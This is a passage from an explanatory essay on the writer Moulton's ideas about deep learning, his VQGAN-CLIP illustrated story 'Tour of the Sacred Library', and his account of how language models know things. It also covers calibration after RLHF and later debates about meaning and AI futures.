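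That conjecture has held up less well than Moulton's own argument about walls. Martinelli and colleagues took four-neuron networks whose starting values were known to lead to success and added one neuron with random values. If having a winning ticket were enough, every run should have succeeded, but only about 65% did. The odds of success also rose far more slowly with width than the number of possible tickets did. Martinelli and colleagues accept that winning tickets exist, but reject the idea that a big network trains well because it contains one. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) also warn against treating lottery tickets and similar surprises as isolated puzzles, because in many prominent cases there is little evidence that they appear in real applications.

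Moulton thought his account was more likely to be incomplete than wrong, and so far that has been a fair description. Simon and colleagues agree that the very large number of dimensions makes training easier, but they expect the full explanation to depend on particular properties of networks and natural data. They also report that loss falls along a predictable curve as networks, data and computing power grow, and that nobody yet knows why. Many theorists suspect that a finite network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, which would explain why larger networks usually work better, but this is unproven.

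The arguments about distances and walls also only cover how training finds parameters that fit the training data. The statisticians' main worry was that such parameters wouldn't work on new data. Beren tried to address that worry with another argument from high dimensions. Flatter minima seem to do better on new data, and they also take up far more space. If one minimum is 1% less curved than another in each of 10,000 directions, the low-loss region around it has more than 10²¹ times the volume, so a random start is much more likely to end up there. Beren called these ideas speculative.

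### *Tour of the Sacred Library*

On 20 July 2021 Moulton published *Tour of the Sacred Library*, a short story with AI-made illustrations. A guide shows a visitor around a vast library, its paper mill and the forest that supplies it. At the end the guide explains that the librarians look after books because every book contains a world. Their own world began when someone described one room, saw it and was so amazed that he went on to describe the rest. According to an afterword, Moulton made the pictures in more or less the same way.

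He used two neural networks. VQGAN turns a grid of numerical codes into an image, and CLIP, from OpenAI, scores how well an image matches a piece of text. VQGAN first makes an image from random codes. CLIP compares it with the prompt, and the computer works out which small changes to the codes would improve the match. It makes those changes and repeats the cycle many times, so the picture gradually takes shape. This is gradient descent again, but it adjusts the codes for one picture and leaves the parameters of both networks unchanged. *VQGAN-CLIP*, the paper on the method, therefore describes it as needing no further training. According to EleutherAI's *VQGAN-CLIP* page, the results tend to be worse than those of purpose-built image generators, but the method is far cheaper.

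One press report wrongly credited Moulton with building the model. He wrote the story and the prompts, but said in the afterword that he had neither written the code nor trained the models, and that he had used a bot on the chat service Discord made by someone called BoneAmputee. Katherine Crowson came up with the idea of combining VQGAN with CLIP, according to the list of contributions by Crowson, Biderman and colleagues.

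Most of the more than 30 prompts took the form "[room] in the sacred library by James Gurney". Gurney illustrated *Dinotopia* and wrote a guide to painting imaginary scenes realistically. CLIP was trained on pictures and text from the internet, where Gurney had posted a lot of his work, so putting his name in a prompt pushed the images toward his style. The prompts left out nearly everything in the story's prose, so most of the detail in the pictures came from the models.

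In the afterword, Moulton described his wonder at what he had made, and said he kept thinking of new rooms because he wanted to see them. He also felt possessive about the Gurney trick, since sharing it would remove whatever was special about his contribution. He called this an insane emotion for someone who was not an artist of any note, and wondered whether art was now "simply reduced to fandom". He shared the trick anyway, and published all the prompts so that others could test future image generators with them.

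His last reaction was fear. He thought the pictures were often good enough to fool a casual viewer, apart from their muddled spaces and the tool's inability to draw faces. Some images from a different tool had shocked him so much that he couldn't sleep. He worried that an artist could spend 20 years learning the craft and days on a piece, only for the piece to disappear in a stream of generated pictures that looked nearly the same.

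He thought AI might do to art and music what it had done to chess and Go. People would still perform for other people, who would enjoy watching a human attempt "a pale imitation of what a pile of linear algebra can do". One reader replied that the linear algebra had been trained on art made by humans. Go is different because a program can improve by playing against itself and counting wins, while a picture has no such score. The comparison also doesn't fit how most illustrators earn a living. Chess fans pay to watch people play, but a publisher who needs a book cover is paying for the picture and may not care who or what made it.

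### Influence on later prompting

The strongest claim for the story's influence comes from an anonymous comment beneath it. The commenter, who gave no examples, wrote that people had mostly added "Unreal Engine" (a video game graphics system) or the names of a few classical artists to their prompts until the story started "a big hunt for new artists".

In *AI-generated illustration accompanying text*, Matuschak calls the story "quite arresting" and says it was the first example of that form he had seen. He found it through the writer Michael Nielsen and considered the reference to Gurney a key insight. This shows that the story reached some influential readers, but not that it changed how people wrote prompts.

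Moulton wasn't the first to improve pictures by adding words about style or quality. On 2 July 2021, eighteen days before the story appeared, *The art of asking nicely* (Willison, 2021) linked to experiments by Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness. Shane added various phrases to a request for a herd of sheep on a green hillside, and "ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper" made the biggest difference. Moulton may have helped popularize the use of a particular illustrator's name, but the only direct evidence for that is the anonymous comment.

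## How language models know things, and his comments on AI risk

Moulton's essay on what language models know, *The Many Ways that Digital Minds Can Know*, came out in 2023. When he posted it to The Motte, he explained that he had been arguing about these models for several years and kept having to rebuild the same arguments, so he had put them in one place. People in these disputes tended to make either minimalist or maximalist claims, and Moulton thought both were right. Roughly, minimalists think that a language model only repeats and rearranges text it has seen, while maximalists think it understands what it is writing about.

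### Coverage and integration

In Moulton's account, a mind made out of text can vary in coverage, which is how much text it has absorbed, and in integration, which is the degree to which that text forms a single coherent model. A search engine has high coverage and low integration because it stores an enormous number of pages and does little to reconcile them. A person has low coverage and high integration because they can read only a tiny fraction of what people have written, but can usually relate one thing they have read to another. Language models are somewhere between the two.

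Moulton added that every point on this spectrum is useful for some tasks. A lawyer who needs the exact wording of a statute is better off with a search engine, while a patient deciding whether to have an operation wants a doctor who can weigh everything together.

For example, suppose a local newspaper reports that the Mill Road bridge will close for the whole of May, and the bus company's website lists the bridge as part of the number 12 route. To answer "When does the bridge close?", a reader needs only the newspaper article, which a search engine will find. To answer "Will the number 12 take its usual route in May?", the reader needs both pages, because neither contains the answer. A search engine can return both if the reader thinks to look for them, but the reader has to put them together, whereas a bus driver who has heard about the closure knows the answer at once.

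A language model trained on both pages could fail on either question. Training adjusts the parameters only slightly for each stretch of text, so the model may not reproduce a fact that appeared once. Even if it can reproduce both facts, it still has to connect them, which it never had to do to predict the next word on either page. The task is much easier if someone pastes both pages into the prompt. Chatbots that search the web do this automatically, so the search engine covers the web and the model combines information from the few pages it returns.

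This is how the minimalist and the maximalist can both be right. A model asked about obscure facts that nobody has written about together will recite each one and miss the connection. But it will reason fluently about a subject that thousands of authors have discussed from every angle, even in cases that none of them mentioned. People go wrong when they generalize from either kind of question to everything the model does.

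The weakness of the scheme is that integration has no unit. Without one, almost any result is compatible with the claim that language models are "intermediate". One possible measure is

integration = joined questions answered correctly / joined questions whose separate facts the model knows

Suppose a tester writes 100 questions like the one about the bus. The model knows both facts for 80 of them and answers 40 of those 80 correctly, so its score is 0.5. The 20 questions where it lacks a fact don't count, because they reflect its coverage. The tester would also have to make sure that no training document gives the answer that combines both facts, or the model could recall it.

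It is also debatable whether people belong at the high end. Many people hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. People also aren't really minds made out of text, because much of what makes their knowledge coherent comes from seeing and handling things. For example, a bus driver knows the Mill Road bridge from driving over it.

Underwood described a more sophisticated version of the minimalist view, which he attributed to Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They call AI a "cultural technology", like libraries, the printing press or language itself, because it transmits patterns of behavior that people have already developed. Underwood pointed out that the rapid progress of the previous decade came from models that learned to imitate vast and varied collections of text and images, not from the discovery of a core of intelligence that made every specific skill possible.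 He doesn't regard this as a lesser achievement, and cited the language researcher Christopher Manning's observation that humans are not orders of magnitude more intelligent than bonobos but gained much more power through language.

In Moulton's terms, that is an argument for the value of coverage. It leaves open how far integration can go, and researchers disagree about that. Underwood noted that some suspect scaling up existing kinds of models will be enough to reach general intelligence, while others, such as Yann LeCun, think it will take a radically different approach. If integration rises with coverage as models grow, the maximalist claims will become true of more subjects; otherwise, bigger models will mostly know more separate facts.

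### Calibration

A reader on The Motte proposed a third property, reflectivity, which is how much a system knows about its own operation. A search engine has a basic form of it if it can show a page explaining that it is down, or report how many results it found. The reader suspected that language models make things up partly because they lack reflectivity, and so can't take their own confidence or uncertainty into account when generating text.

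Another reader blamed the way companies finish their models. After the initial training on text, they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The reader cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Before RLHF the model was well calibrated, meaning that when it put the chance of being right at 80%, it was right about 80% of the time. Afterward, according to the reader, it would act certain when it was right only 70% of the time, and claim to be unable to answer when it had a 30% chance of being right. The reader had heard that raters prefer complete certainty, even when the answer is wrong. (OpenAI's comparison used the probabilities that the model assigned to multiple-choice answers. It didn't test whether the model could describe its confidence in words.)

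A third participant couldn't see how anyone could train a model to be uncertain. A model's uncertainty depends on what it has learned so far, and no training text contains that information.

Part of the answer is that ordinary training already does this. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to an answer that turns out to be right in a fraction *q* of similar cases. With the cross-entropy loss, its average loss is

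−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This average loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If the answer is right 70% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. At 0.99 the average loss is 1.39, because the loss is so large when the answer is wrong. Gradient descent therefore pushes the model toward probabilities that match how often the answer is right, and nobody has to label the gaps in its knowledge. This fits another reader's view that calibration emerged in GPT-4 without anyone aiming for it.

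Human ratings can reward something else. Suppose raters give a confident correct answer 1 point, a hedged answer 0.6 and a confident wrong answer 0.2, because they often fail to notice the mistake. A confident answer with a 70% chance of being right then earns 0.76 points on average, more than a hedged one, but with a 30% chance it earns only 0.44. The best policy is to sound certain whenever the chance is above 50% and to decline whenever it is below. This closely matches the pattern the reader described, in which the model rounded middling confidence steeply up or down.

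Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities may be unable to report them, which is closer to what the first reader meant by reflectivity. Two people in the thread pointed to *Inference-Time Intervention*, which found that a small language model, LLaMA-7B, contained information about what was true that did not reach its output. The researchers trained a separate classifier to pick out true answers from the numbers inside the network. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the classifier was about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. When the researchers shifted some of those internal numbers in the direction associated with truth as the model was writing, its answers improved significantly.

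One reader thought it was easier to have a model assess its confidence after reasoning through a problem than before. Written reasoning gives the model something to check. It should also help with integration, because a model that has written down both the date of the bridge closure and the route of the bus no longer has to connect two facts stored in its parameters.

### Comments on X and Bluesky

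In 2025 and 2026 Moulton made several shorter arguments about language models on X and Bluesky. One was that text written by a model can have meaning even if no human ever reads it, because code and mathematics have effects. For example, if a model writes a program that turns on the heating at six in the morning and a computer runs it, the house gets warm whether or not anyone has looked at the code. Similarly, a proof-checking program will accept a valid formal proof and reject an invalid one without a human reader.

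The philosophical paper *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* takes the opposite view. It argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain kinds of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. On this view, Moulton's examples don't show that a model's words have meaning, because plenty of things have effects without meaning anything, as when a falling rock breaks a window.

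But code is a harder case than a rock, because the rules of a programming language determine what a program does, whether it was written by a person, by a model or by accident. The paper anticipates and rejects a similar argument about ordinary language, that a model can borrow the meanings of words from the community that uses them. The disagreement is therefore about whether public rules are enough to give a text meaning or whether someone also has to mean something by it. The answer has little practical importance, since the paper accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what models write.

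Whether a mind produced a text matters more when the reader cares about the writer. The LessWrong post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that people who exchange words mainly want to engage with the mind that produced them. It concludes that nobody should share a model's text as if a person had written it, since such text had no such mind behind it as of 2025. A commenter on the post replied that most text is about the world, and that its accuracy matters much more than whether a humanlike mind produced it. Moulton chose the examples that best suit his case. Nobody needs to know what the author of a sorting program was feeling, but a letter of condolence is worth very little if nobody meant it.

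Moulton also suggested that humans may learn from few samples by using a lot of computation. This is relevant to a common argument against language models, which is that they must be learning in some inferior way because they need vastly more text than a child does.

A rough calculation shows that this is at least possible. Suppose a 13-year-old has heard 100 million words, and the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Over 13 years, or about 4 × 10⁸ seconds, the child's brain has done 4 × 10²³ calculations, or 4 × 10¹⁵ per word. Training a network takes about six calculations per parameter for each word, which comes to about 10¹² per word for GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters. The child has therefore used roughly 4,000 times as much computation per word. If people use some of that computation to work out how each new thing fits with what they already know, that would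 explain how they can combine low coverage with high integration.

But the figure for the brain is little more than a guess, and estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Most of the brain's activity also has nothing to do with words. The opposing view is that children learn from many samples, because they spend every waking hour seeing, hearing and touching the things that words refer to. Evolution may have given them a head start over a network that starts with random parameters. Either could explain the gap without extra computation per word.

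Moulton also compared the denial of AI progress on Bluesky to climate denial. The network has a reputation for hostility to AI. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Yan described how a developer shared a million public Bluesky posts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, on 26 November 2024. Many users responded with profanity and accusations of theft and privacy violations, and people who worked on AI felt unwelcome.

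Those complaints are about consent, though, and someone can make them while accepting that the models work. The comparison with climate denial is fair for people who insist that language models can't do things that anyone can watch them do, and the models' rapid improvement has made that position harder to defend. It is unfair to people who doubt predictions about where AI is heading, because AI researchers don't agree about superintelligence the way climate scientists broadly agree about the cause of global warming. Underwood, for instance, accepts that progress has been rapid but cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI is unlikely to far exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks.

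The comparison is also unlikely to persuade the people it describes. The blogger Reece (2025) admired the technology writer Anil Dash for trying to have a nuanced conversation about AI on Bluesky, but thought the subject had become so divisive that debate was counterproductive. He wrote that AI researchers were staying on X and wouldn't move to a place where people would just criticize them.

### AI risk

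Moulton doesn't appear to have written anything long about the risk of AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. He also seems to have had little to do with LessWrong, the main forum for arguments about that risk. When a reader on The Motte urged him to post his essay there, he replied that he hadn't read enough of the site to know its norms.

The closest thing to a statement on the subject is a post that Underwood cited in July 2025. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about a future with superintelligent AI. Altman hoped that people a thousand years from now would have jobs that look "very fake" to us but feel important and satisfying to the people doing them. Underwood credited Moulton with explaining why this story is unappealing. Underwood himself objected that superintelligence seems to replace human agency,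 so it isn't clear what people would get to do.

One possible reply, from Altman's essay, is that the satisfaction would be real even if the jobs seem pointless to us. Many of today's jobs would presumably have looked pointless to a medieval farmer, yet the people who do them don't generally feel that their lives are fake. But the farmer's descendants still ran their own affairs, so the analogy is much weaker if machines make all the important decisions.

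Underwood also thought the end of Moulton's post hinted at another objection, that Altman's future isn't very believable, and he developed this one himself. Stories about a society run by superintelligent AI assume that people will agree to let the smartest system decide, but Underwood thought people had never behaved that way and shouldn't. He argued that if someone automated the panels that award research grants, the system would develop blind spots and need outside criticism, which another AI could provide only if someone independent controlled it. It is unknown how much of this Moulton would accept.

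A person could find Altman's story of the future unappealing whether they expect superintelligence to kill everyone or think it is impossible. In 2021, after making his illustrations, Moulton described his fear of what image generators would do to artists. He has no known public estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and no known position on whether governments or companies should slow AI development.
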